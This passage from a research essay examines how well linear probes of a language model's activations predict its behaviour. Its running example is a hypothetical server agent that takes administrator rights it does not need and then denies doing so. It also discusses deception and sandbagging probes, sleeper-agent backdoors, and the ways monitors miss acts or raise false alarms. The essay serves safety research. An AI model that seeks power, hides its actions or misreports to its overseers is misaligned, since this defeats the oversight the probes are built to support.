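Villuri and colleagues studied knowledge, and their results apply only partly to dispositions. A logic question has a correct answer, so a model that always says YES is making mistakes, and moving its threshold corrects an error. But an agent that never takes rights it doesn't need is behaving well. Its high threshold may be what safety training was meant to produce, so lowering it would not correct an error.

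The threshold could still matter for safety. In the logic task, changing the wording often moved it. If the same holds for misconduct, which these experiments don't test, an agent with a strong disposition and a high threshold could behave well under one prompt and badly under another. An agent with a weak disposition would be safer, even if both behaved perfectly in the original test.

Measuring the threshold is also harder for an agent. A YES–NO question has one margin, but an agent can take administrator rights with many different commands, and it can do many other things instead. A researcher could stop the agent just before its decision and compare the probabilities of two commands, but the result would depend on which two the researcher picked. Counting how often the agent takes the rights over repeated runs of the same situation avoids this problem, but a rare act requires a large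 number of runs. Villuri and colleagues also used only artificial tasks in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Comparing rankings and varying difficulty

Accuracy depends on a threshold and AUC doesn't, so comparing an AUC of 0.96 with an accuracy of 50% exaggerates what the probe adds. A fair comparison would be between the probe's AUC of 0.96 and the margin's 0.89, or between the probe's accuracy of 90% and the model's corrected accuracy of 81%. For an agent, the researcher should compare the probe's readings with how often the agent acts over repeated runs, not with a single yes or no. If the behavior never varies, it can't correlate with any reading, and the researcher needs an easier act. Reasoning can cause a milder form of this problem by leaving little variation in the behavior, as it did for Kaplan's models.

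For the administrator permission, the researcher could write three versions of the repair task. In the first, the documentation shows the command that grants the rights. In the second, the agent has to find the command, and in the third, it has to complete several steps. The researcher should also run each version with direct instructions to take the rights, because an agent that can't take them would otherwise seem to have a high threshold.

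The act itself has to stay the same when its difficulty changes. Adding a warning makes taking the rights harder, but it also turns the act into disobeying the warning. Granting the rights by default makes getting them easier, but the agent then gets them without doing anything.

The researcher would then test two checkpoints with different probe readings on every version of the task. If a high threshold was hiding a real difference in disposition, the checkpoint with the higher reading should take the rights more often once the act is easy enough. If both checkpoints take them equally often at moderate rates, the threshold doesn't explain the weak link between the probe and the behavior. If neither takes them even in the easiest version, the researcher can't tell from this test whether the probe's ranking is right.

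## Designing a test of the mismatch explanation

Suppose a power-seeking probe correlates at only 0.20 with how often an agent takes administrator rights it doesn't need. Mismatch could be the cause, but so could noise, a mislabeled probe or a high threshold. If a researcher switches to a better-matched probe and the correlation rises, the new probe may just be better overall. A fair test has to vary the match while keeping the probes and the behavior the same.

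### Four pairings of probe and behavior

The smallest design that tests the mismatch explanation has two probes and two behavioral scores. The narrow probe covers only taking unneeded administrator rights, and the broad probe covers power-seeking in many kinds of situations. Both probes use the same layer and the same number of training examples, so neither has an obvious advantage. The single-act score is the share of runs in which the agent takes the rights during the backup repair, and the battery score is a total over 100 varied situations.

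The researcher obtains both readings and both scores for every unit and correlates each reading with each score. A single response can't have a battery score, so the units have to be versions of a model, such as fine-tuned checkpoints. The made-up correlations below show what three explanations predict.

| Pairing | Mismatch is to blame | Broad probe is better | Behavior departs from representation |
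|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow probe, single act (matched) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Narrow probe, battery | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Broad probe, single act | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Broad probe, battery (matched) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

If mismatch is the explanation, each probe will predict the behavior that matches its level of generality much better than it predicts the other behavior. The mismatched correlations needn't be zero, because taking administrator rights is one form of power-seeking. If the probes instead differ in quality, the better probe will predict both behaviors more accurately than the other probe does.

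Comparing average correlations can mislead. In the "broad probe is better" column, the matched pairings average 0.345 and the mismatched ones 0.285, even though matching has no effect in that column. Each correlation is a probe's quality (0.3 or 0.6) multiplied by a behavior's precision (0.5 or 0.9), and the matched average is higher because the better probe happens to be paired with the more precise behavioral score. Comparing products avoids this problem. The product is 0.081 for both the matched correlations (0.15 × 0.54) and the mismatched ones (0.27 × 0.30). In the mismatch column, the matched product is 0.275 and the mismatched product is 0.03. Ideally, each matched correlation should also exceed both mismatched ones.

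Low correlations everywhere are the hardest result to interpret because they could reflect a dissociation, two bad probes, or behavior that hardly varies. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, list three explanations for why two measures of a trait might fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. The third would be a good guess if the narrow probe predicted the single act well but the broad probe failed to predict the battery.

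### Adding a second context

The researcher can extend the design by running every version of the agent under two system prompts, one that mentions monitoring of the server and one that doesn't. Taking both readings and both scores under each prompt gives four readings and four scores, and therefore 16 correlations between them. Four of these pairs match in both generality and context, eight match in only one, and four match in neither. If both kinds of mismatch matter, the correlations should be highest for pairs that match in both and lowest for pairs that match in neither.

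The full test takes 19,200 runs, because each of the 80 versions needs 20 runs of the single act and one run of each battery situation in both contexts. A researcher who can run only part of the test should keep the context fixed and run the four pairings, or keep one matched pairing and vary the context.

### How reliable each measure is

The researcher should check the reliability of each probe reading and behavioral score before interpreting any pattern. The obvious check, comparing results from two halves of the test items, can miss the main source of error.

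In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined trait directions for whether a model recognizes an evaluation, similar to those Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 5. Noël paired each of six prompts that announce an evaluation with each of six that resemble ordinary use, producing 36 directions, and kept the task text the same. Directions built from separate halves of the items were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction), but directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37.

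The conclusion also depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. A score from a single wording measured differences between the models with a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test items would have raised this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.54. Four models are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, and estimates of single-wording reliability for three model families ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. These are all very low, so each probe in a crossed design should average over several wordings.

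With reasonable reliabilities in hand, the researcher can use the formula from classical test theory to estimate what the correlation would be without noise. For an observed correlation of 0.20 and reliabilities of 0.80 for the probe and 0.30 for the single act, it gives

0.20 / √(0.80 × 0.30) = 0.20 / 0.49 ≈ 0.41

If the same probe correlates at 0.33 with a battery whose reliability is 0.80, the corrected value is again 0.41 (0.33 / 0.80). The battery's apparent advantage would then come entirely from its lower noise, not from a better match.

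The correction enlarges the uncertainty along with the estimate. With 73 units, the 95% interval around the observed correlation of 0.20 runs from −0.03 to 0.41, so the corrected interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.84. That interval assumes the reliabilities are known exactly, which they rarely are. If the reliability of the single act were 0.15 instead of 0.30, the corrected correlation would be 0.58. With Noël's 0.018 as the reliability of the probe and 0.80 as that of the behavior, it would be 1.67, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

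The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If an odd phrase in the system prompt raises both the reading and the misconduct, the observed correlation is already too high and the correction inflates it. Correcting only one side is more cautious. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) did this when comparing correlations in human and model answers, because it had no equivalent reliability estimate for the models. A corrected correlation describes ideal measures, but a monitor has to work with the noisy reading, so the observed 0.20 is the relevant figure for its performance.

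### Positive controls

A low probe reading is weak evidence that a property is absent unless the probe would have given a high reading if the property were present. A positive control tests this by applying the probe to cases where the property is known to be present.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's billing fraud. They compared each rating with a probe reading at the same token. The probe scale is set so that texts stating a motive outright are at 1 and texts stating its opposite are at 0. When the doctor reported the fraud internally or to the authorities, the probe reading for intent to harm the colleague was 0.10 to 0.16, and the model's ratings of that intent were also close to zero.

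The probe might have been unable to detect malice in such a story, so Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague. The reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A subtler sentence that gave the doctor a reason for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. These increases make it much more plausible that the model represented little malice in the original story.

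The control for self-interest was less convincing. When the story stated the motive, the reading rose to only 0.57 to 0.68. A hint that the two doctors were competing for a position raised the rating by 0.50 but the reading by just 0.03. A probe can therefore pass an easy control and miss a subtler form of the same property. Tests of the power-seeking probes should include both explicit and subtle cases, such as an agent instructed to take the rights and an agent given only a reason to want them.

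### Why chance is too weak a comparison

A probe that beats chance may still do no better than a classifier that never sees the activations. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is a clear example, although it studies planning rather than a disposition. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of small symbolic mazes and chose between two routes. Just before the answer, a probe had to identify an intermediate stop on the route the model was about to reject.

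The probe chose among six candidate stops and had to be right in two related versions of the maze, so guessing would score about 0.028. In the final test on 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, no better than chance. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B scored 0.195. Comparing a probe only with chance can therefore mislead, since a probe that scored 0.10 would have beaten chance more than threefold and still predicted much worse than the baseline.

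The failure doesn't show that the model ignored the rejected route. Sion later found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even stops listed in the prompt, so it would have failed a positive control. An improved probe scored 0.688 on the development data, but it may have worked by elimination. Each maze had only two stops at that depth, and a control that identified the chosen stop and then selected the other one scored 0.818.

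Sion then built pairs of mazes that had the same choice and candidate stops but differed in which stop led to a reward on the rejected route. The first probe failed its positive control, scoring 0.399 against a required 0.80. With more training data and a better choice of layer, the probe passed with 0.886, but it identified the rejected continuation only 52.1% of the time (chance was 50%). That result is exploratory but far more informative than the first failure.

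Even the assumed chance level can be wrong. Sion initially assumed that a guessing probe would get both mazes in a pair right 25% of the time. But if its two guesses are always opposite, it gets both right 50% of the time. In a simulation, a probe of this kind with no information counted as a success under the original rule every time.

A text baseline is easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits the same kind of classifier to these counts as to the activations. In Noël's study, word counts separated the evaluation prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier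 and always guessing the most common answer.

A word-count baseline is easy to beat when a text's meaning depends on more than its vocabulary. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a stronger baseline, a separate model that turns the whole text into 3,072 numbers. A probe that beats this baseline has an advantage over that way of representing the text, but the text may still contain the information. Results can also depend on when the probe is applied. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes outperformed a text baseline modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards. The baseline read the input text, so part of the later advantage may come from information in the written reasoning.

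In the crossed design, the researcher should also train a narrow and a broad text classifier on the same examples as the probes and test them in the same four pairings. If the classifiers show the same pattern as the probes, matching has improved the prediction, but the improvement is not evidence about the model's internal state.

### Checks against other traits

A power-seeking probe that beats the text baseline may still measure something broader, such as a general readiness to misbehave. Researchers can test for this with Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait–multimethod matrix*, in which they measure at least two traits with at least two methods each and correlate every pair of measurements. In this made-up example, the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

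| | Power-seeking probe | Deception probe | Power-seeking battery | Deception battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking probe | (0.80) | | | |
| Deception probe | 0.62 | (0.80) | | |
| Power-seeking battery | 0.35 | 0.33 | (0.75) | |
| Deception battery | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.50 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should clearly correlate. Here they do, at 0.35 and 0.36.
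- These correlations should exceed those between different traits measured by different methods. Here they barely do, since the others are 0.33 and 0.31.
- They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Here they don't, because the two probes correlate at 0.62 and the two batteries at 0.50.
- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used, which requires at least three traits to check.

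The deception probe predicts power-seeking almost as well as the power-seeking probe does, so there is little reason to think that either measures its own trait. The 0.35 alone is therefore not enough to show that the power-seeking probe works.

Real data often look worse. Campbell and Fiske reanalyzed a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. They warn that unreliable measures distort the comparisons. A recent extension, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, addresses this by applying the matrix to latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates from several indicators of each trait.

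In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) come close to such a matrix for probes, but use self-reports instead of behavior. They asked eight models to rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity during conversations, and measured each state with a probe. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of 32 cases, when about 8 would be expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The four probes weren't just copies of one another, since their directions were only partly similar.

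Changing the input provides a more direct check. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why accuracy can't replace it. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUC of 1. Only the second score changes when someone edits a review to add or remove praise for the food.

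Klein trained probes for service on reviews in which opinions of the service and the food usually agreed. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes that matched the best probe's accuracy, changing only the opinion of the food shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Training on reviews in which the two opinions varied independently removed much of this effect. Choosing probes by how well they ranked reviews with conflicting opinions also reduced it, but slightly lowered accuracy. For power-seeking, the equivalent edit might turn an honest report of the agent's actions into a deceptive one without changing which rights the agent takes.

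### How many independent units

Kraus's human studies found correlations of 0.54 for matched attitudes and 0.13 for general ones. To find out how many units would reveal such a difference between two independent groups, the researcher converts each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which gives 0.604 and 0.131. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

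n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / (0.604 − 0.131))² ≈ 73

Here 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. Smaller differences require far more units. Distinguishing 0.40 from 0.25 takes about 557 units in each group, because their z values differ by only 0.168.

The crossed design usually needs fewer units, because it computes all the correlations from the same ones. If the two probes correlate at 0.3, about 55 units in total would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.54 from one of 0.13 for one behavior. Samples of this size are feasible, since one study made 73 to 89 altered versions of each base model.

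These calculations count only independent units, which share no source of variation beyond what the study is about. Ten checkpoints from one training run, for example, are not ten independent models. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent units is N / (1 + (m − 1)c), where N is the number of observations, m is the number in each cluster, and c is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. For 1,000 responses, 20 from each of 50 situations, with a correlation of 0.5 within situations, the effective number is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95.

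Several studies count groups of related items, rather than single items, as their independent units. Sion's final test set has 4,800 mazes but only 300 independent families, each with 16 variants. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* scored 14,400 statements but used the 30 personas as the units when testing how models and probes interact. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling medical facts, so that the true and false versions of a fact enter or leave the sample together.

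### Fixing the specification in advance

A researcher who tries enough probes will find one that seems to match the behavior. With 50 units and 16 unrelated probes that measure nothing relevant, the best probe will correlate with the behavior at about 0.25 on average. Noël's 36 wordings offer even more choice, and a researcher could have picked one to support either conclusion about model size. The best scores for each dataset in Natarajan and colleagues' deception study may be too high for the same reason.

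Before seeing any correlations, the researcher should record the target, action, context and time of each measure and state which pairings count as matched. Someone who doesn't know the results should check that judgment, as the blind coder did for Kurdi and colleagues. The researcher should also fix the wordings, layer, token position, units and baselines in advance, and state which result would count against the mismatch explanation.

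Researchers can still explore, as long as they use separate data. Wu and Shi developed their measurements in a pilot, then registered the layers, exclusion criteria and decision rule before generating new simulated respondents for the main test. Sion fixed the probe and its baselines, sealed the test data and opened them once. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, but the probe beat only one. Sion reported the failure and labeled all later analyses as exploratory.

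### Partial versions of the design

As of early December 2026, no published probe study seems to have tested both narrow and broad probes against both single acts and batteries, let alone in two contexts. Natarajan and colleagues tested each of their 16 deception probes on all 16 types of deception, so their probes and targets were all narrow, and they included no battery. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tested a probe for harmful behavior on labels for the model's self-assessment, and a probe for self-assessment on labels for harmful behavior. It found the two probe directions nearly unrelated, but didn't vary the generality of the probes or targets. Kocielnik and colleagues crossed specific and broad questions with shared and separate conversations, but used self-reports instead of probes.

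*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) measured how much a comparison can change when only the target changes. The study scored 720 replies on whether a prompt had tried to induce a trait, such as sycophancy, and on whether the trait appeared in the reply. A classifier on the activations of a small auditing model was better than a large AI judge at predicting whether a prompt had tried to induce the trait (AUC 0.804 versus 0.718), but the judge was better at predicting whether the trait appeared (0.811 versus 0.690).

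The reversal depended on output format, because the judge gave only a yes or no while the classifier gave a continuous score. When both gave the same kind of output, the judge matched the classifier on the first target and clearly beat it on the second. But the gap between them still changed by 0.17 to 0.24 between targets. A crossed design should therefore give every predictor the same output format and compare the size of the gap between predictors as well as their ranking.

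Shin's result supports the idea that the target matters, but it doesn't test ordinary probes, because the auditing model read replies that other models had written. Another AI judge labeled whether the trait appeared, which may have favored the judge in the comparison.

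## Weak links that remain after matching

A probe and a behavioral test can measure the same thing, in the same prompt and at the same token, and still disagree. Few studies come close to establishing such a dissociation. In one that does, there was a clear gap between the two measures for two of the four motives studied.

### A probe and a rating at the same token

Wu and Shi wanted to know whether Gemma 4 12B reports the motives it represents. In their billing-fraud story, a doctor either keeps quiet or informs the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The model rated 12 statements about the doctor from 1 to 6, three for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. Models rate the doctor's motives more charitably than people do. A low rating for intent to harm could mean that the model represents little of it, or that the model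 represents it but learned in training not to report it.

Each prompt contained one statement and stopped just before the model would write a digit. A single pass through the model then supplied both a rating and an internal reading. The rating was the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by their probabilities, so a model that gave 5 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4 would score 5.4. The internal reading came from the probe for the same motive.

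The probes' training texts described 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach about something. Each event appeared in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the person's motive. Wu and Shi converted each score x for the doctor, whether a reading or a rating, to their common scale with the formula (x − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀), where m₁ is the average score for texts stating the motive and m₀ is the average for texts stating its opposite. They treated duty as the opposite of intent to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. A rating above 1 is higher than the model's average rating for texts that state the motive outright.

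The decision rule, registered in advance, used the compliance-office and authorities versions. A motive would count as amplified if the 95% interval for the rating minus the reading lay above zero in both versions, and as suppressed if it lay below zero in both. The main test used 200 new personas per version, which the model adopted as survey respondents. These are the results for the compliance office:

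| Motive | Internal reading | Rating | Rating minus reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |

The authorities version gave similar results. The test found no difference between the probe readings and the model's ratings for self-interest and intent to harm, so the model apparently both represents and reports little malice. For duty and concern, the ratings were much higher than the readings, by more than one point on the six-point scale in the case of duty.

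The result for intent to harm is less secure than it looks, because the estimate of −0.12 is at the edge of its interval. Wu and Shi repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the 70 events and took the middle 95% of the results, nearly all of which were above the original estimate. Another standard method, the basic bootstrap, corrects for such a shift by reflecting the interval around the estimate. It would give about −0.30 to −0.12 here and −0.36 to −0.15 for the authorities version, which would count as suppression. Even then, the suppression would be much smaller than the excess for duty and concern.

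### Positive controls, free text and steering

The probe for intent to harm passed its positive controls, since its reading rose when the story stated or hinted at malice. The low reading for concern needs the same check. When the story said that the doctor wanted to protect the patients, the reading for the compliance-office version rose from 0.05 to 0.67, so the probe can detect concern there. The check gave no result for the authorities version because the model didn't answer any of the 600 prompts with a digit. When the story said that the doctor acted from duty, the duty reading rose to between 0.84 and 0.92.

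Wu and Shi also had the model complete a sentence about why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. At most 1% of its completions gave a hostile motive, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. Adding a grudge to the story raised the model's share to between 55% and 93%. These results fit the low reading for intent to harm. But when the employee reported internally or to the regulator, only 35% of the model's completions gave duty as the motive, compared with 72% to 74% of people's answers. The model's tendency to overstate duty may therefore depend on the rating format, although the story also differed.

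Wu and Shi steered a model using the difference between its average activations for texts stating a motive and for texts stating the opposite. They added a multiple of this difference at the answer token and compared the model's ratings of the motives with those of earlier human participants. Adding 0.88 of the difference for intent to harm, or 0.92 for self-interest, brought the model's rating of that motive to the human level. For concern, a shift of 0.27 toward the opposite was enough. The duty rating hardly changed for shifts up to 0.8, then fell steeply, and was 0.80 points below the human level at a full shift.

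Steering toward intent to harm also raised the ratings for self-interest, almost to the human level, and for concern, which was already too high. The steering directions differed from those the probes read. In an earlier test on intent to harm, moderate shifts along the probe's own weights barely changed the rating, and large ones stopped the model from answering with a digit. The experiment therefore shows that these activations influence the ratings, but not that the model uses the directions the probes read.

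### What could be wrong with the common scale

The results depend on where the scale puts zero, but the excess for duty and concern remained when Wu and Shi tried two other zero points. A reading near zero doesn't show that a character had the opposite motive. The doctor's reading for concern was close to that of self-interested people, while the reading for self-interest was close to that of people acting out of concern. The doctor can't resemble both groups, so the story more likely produced little signal for either motive.

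A more serious problem is that the probe and the rating may measure different things. Every training event appeared with all four motives, so the act did not help the probe predict the motive. A rating, however, can take the act into account. Someone who reports fraud to a compliance office probably does want "to do the right thing", which is one of the three duty statements, even if the story gives no motive. This mismatch may therefore account for some of the excess. Training another probe on events where the act suggests the motive would help to test this.

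The gap for concern is large enough to be a good candidate for a dissociation, but it is about what one model says about a fictional doctor, not what the model itself is disposed to do.

### Knowing that a question has no answer

Llama 3.1 8B is a more disputed case. SelfAware is a collection of 3,369 questions, about 31% of them unanswerable. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt separates the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%. Yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, so it seems to answer even when it represents internally that a question has no answer.

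A high threshold, like the one Villuri and colleagues found for logic questions, doesn't explain this. If the model abstained only when its internal signal of unanswerability passed a high threshold, the questions it declined should have had the most extreme readings. Instead, their readings were slightly less extreme than those of the unanswerable questions it answered (−1.47 versus −1.82, where lower means more unanswerable). The model also abstained on 27.4% of the *answerable* questions. As a test of answerability, its abstentions have a balanced accuracy of 48.5%, about chance.

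This still isn't strong evidence of a dissociation, because whether a question is answerable doesn't determine whether the model should abstain. The unanswerable questions include matters of opinion and predictions, which an assistant can usefully discuss without claiming to know the answer. Declining an answerable trivia question can also be right if the model doesn't know the answer. A small AI model classified which responses counted as abstentions, and humans checked only 15 of them. A probe trained directly on correct abstention reached at most 74.1%.

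The link is much stronger when researchers build the measure around abstention. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave two models passages that might not contain the answer and told them to reply "unanswerable" when it was missing. They chose, from many candidate directions, the one that most increased the probability of that reply when added to the activations. Adding it strongly enough made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient.

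In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained one probe for whether a mathematics problem is solvable and another for whether the model's written reasoning treats it as solvable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first probe had an AUC of 0.655 and the second 0.844, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.255. Across seven models, made-up solutions differed from abstentions more on the written-reasoning probe than on the solvability probe. These results give some support to the mismatch explanation. However, the low similarity doesn't prove that the two probes measure different things, because Noël's directions for a single property also differed widely when only the wording changed. The written-reasoning probe may also be detecting words the model has already produced.

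*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that a classifier using only the words of the question predicts answerability on SelfAware with an AUC of 0.87. The word classifier reached only 0.59 on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. Wagner also asked the models directly about the questions, which matches the probe better than waiting for them to abstain. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

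| Questions | What the model's output measures | Probe | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | Whether it abstains | 97.4% balanced accuracy | 48.5% balanced accuracy |
| SelfAware | Whether it says it can answer correctly | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.81 |
| CREPE | Whether it says the assumption is sound | AUC 0.73 | AUC 0.65 |

The gap between the probe and the model's output is much smaller when the model is asked directly. On SelfAware, the output goes from chance to fairly accurate, though the two rows use different statistics. On CREPE, a gap of 0.08 remains, and the probe did better than every output measure in all five models Wagner tested.

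When Wagner told Llama to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions with a false assumption, but also to 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then gave the instruction only for questions that the probe flagged, and the rates fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of objections that were correct rose from about 56% to 75%. The probe therefore supplied information that the model wasn't using well on its own. Most of the contrast between 97.4% and 24.4% looks like mismatch, but there is probably also a modest dissociation.

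*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a classifier on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap, but that figure comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUC. A high threshold for raising an alarm in the written answers could produce such a difference. Activations also differed between the hazards the model caught and those it missed (AUC 0.814), so the model may not have represented both equally well.

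*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes cases closer to a true dissociation, in which an agent correctly reports that a direction is blocked and then moves that way. The report and the move concern the same wall and happen at almost the same moment. But there are only three such examples, and they compare the agent's action with its own report rather than with a probe's output.

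### False statements in character

A model playing Darwin may say that the "luminiferous aether" carries light. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested whether such a role also changes the model's internal truth readings. It used 15 historical characters and, for each, statements the character would have believed but that are false today. On the paper's scale, known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1.

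Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character as Darwin made it identify as Darwin 98.4% of the time, but the probe readings for Darwin's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. This can look like a dissociation if the behavioral test only records what the model asserts, because those assertions show what Darwin would say, while the probe is meant to measure what the model represents as true.

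Whether the model stands by a claim when challenged is a better match for belief. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the fine-tuned model defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would accept. The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew the claim about the aether but stayed in character, admitting that he knew little physics. The probe readings helped predict which statements the model would defend. It defended about 7% of statements with readings one standard deviation below average and 27% of those with readings one standard deviation above. But the correlation between readings and defense was only 0.21, so the link remained weak even with this better match.

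More intensive character training raised the readings by 0.124 and the defense rate to 62%. In models trained on harmful medical advice, which made them misaligned more broadly, the readings rose by 0.28 and the defense rate was 56%. The study concludes that similar behavior can hide different internal changes. That may be true, but these figures are poorly matched. Character training was tested on outdated beliefs, and the medical-advice models were tested on offensive falsehoods. The medical-advice models' 0.28 rise also covers only statements about historical atrocities, while their 56% defense rate covers 13 categories.

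Roles can change truth readings a great deal. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a model disagreed about whether they were conscious. Gemma 3 27B's factuality readings swung back and forth as it took each side. The role-play study used a different model, topic and conversation length, so it isn't clear why the results differ. In either case, a lie detector built on the assumption that a model has one fixed set of beliefs may flag a change of role as a lie.

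### Does matching defeat the purpose of a probe?

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that monitoring outputs isn't enough, because a model may write something harmless while its internal reasoning is misaligned. On this view, a probe is valuable because it can disagree with behavior. A researcher who discards every probe that disagrees would lose the ones that detect misaligned reasoning that doesn't show in the output.

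This is a good objection to choosing probes for their agreement with visible behavior. It doesn't apply to matching the specifications of the two measures, which makes them target the same thing without requiring them to agree. Wu and Shi matched the prompt and the token and still found a gap between the measures for two motives, so a difference in setting or timing can't explain it.

Suppose the server log shows that the server agent took administrator rights, but the agent reports that it took none. The researcher should first test the probe against the log, in episodes where the agent took the rights and episodes where it didn't. If the probe is accurate there, a disagreement between the probe and the agent's report is evidence that the agent is denying something it represents. Without that test, the disagreement could mean that the probe is inaccurate.

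A deliberate mismatch is informative when the researcher starts with a matched pair of measures that already agree, changes one element, and predicts the effect. For example, taking the probe reading with reasoning off and scoring behavior with it on can expose drift that reasoning hides. Changing the system prompt at the same time would make the result much harder to interpret.

### When nobody knows the harmful act in advance

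A developer can't train a narrow probe for an act that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* studied models trained to behave normally until a trigger made them pursue a hidden, dangerous goal. The researchers built probes from general contrasts, such as answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the model is doing something dangerous. These probes predicted when the models would switch to the harmful behavior with an AUC above 0.99, although the probes' training examples contained no information about the trigger or the act. The researchers had deliberately trained this behavior into the models, so it may have been easier to detect than behavior that arose by accident.

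Broad probes can also fail on a new model. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' general deception probe originally had an AUC above 0.96 on sandbagging, but that their own version, in Gemma 2 9B, did little better than chance. It also flagged harmless fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX, the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies correctly didn't.

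False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the scores of harmful and harmless episodes follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.99 can catch about 83% of harmful episodes while flagging 1% of harmless ones. If ten of 100,000 episodes were harmful, it would catch about eight of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A broad probe is therefore better suited to choosing which episodes to investigate than to blocking actions automatically. A follow-up question, a narrower probe or a check of the logs can then establish what happened.

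Testing such a probe only on the acts in its training data would provide little evidence of how well it detects unknown ones. For the server agent, the researcher could train the probe without any examples of one kind of power-seeking, such as keeping passwords, and then test it on that kind. Repeating this for each kind would show how well the probe detects acts that its designer didn't include.
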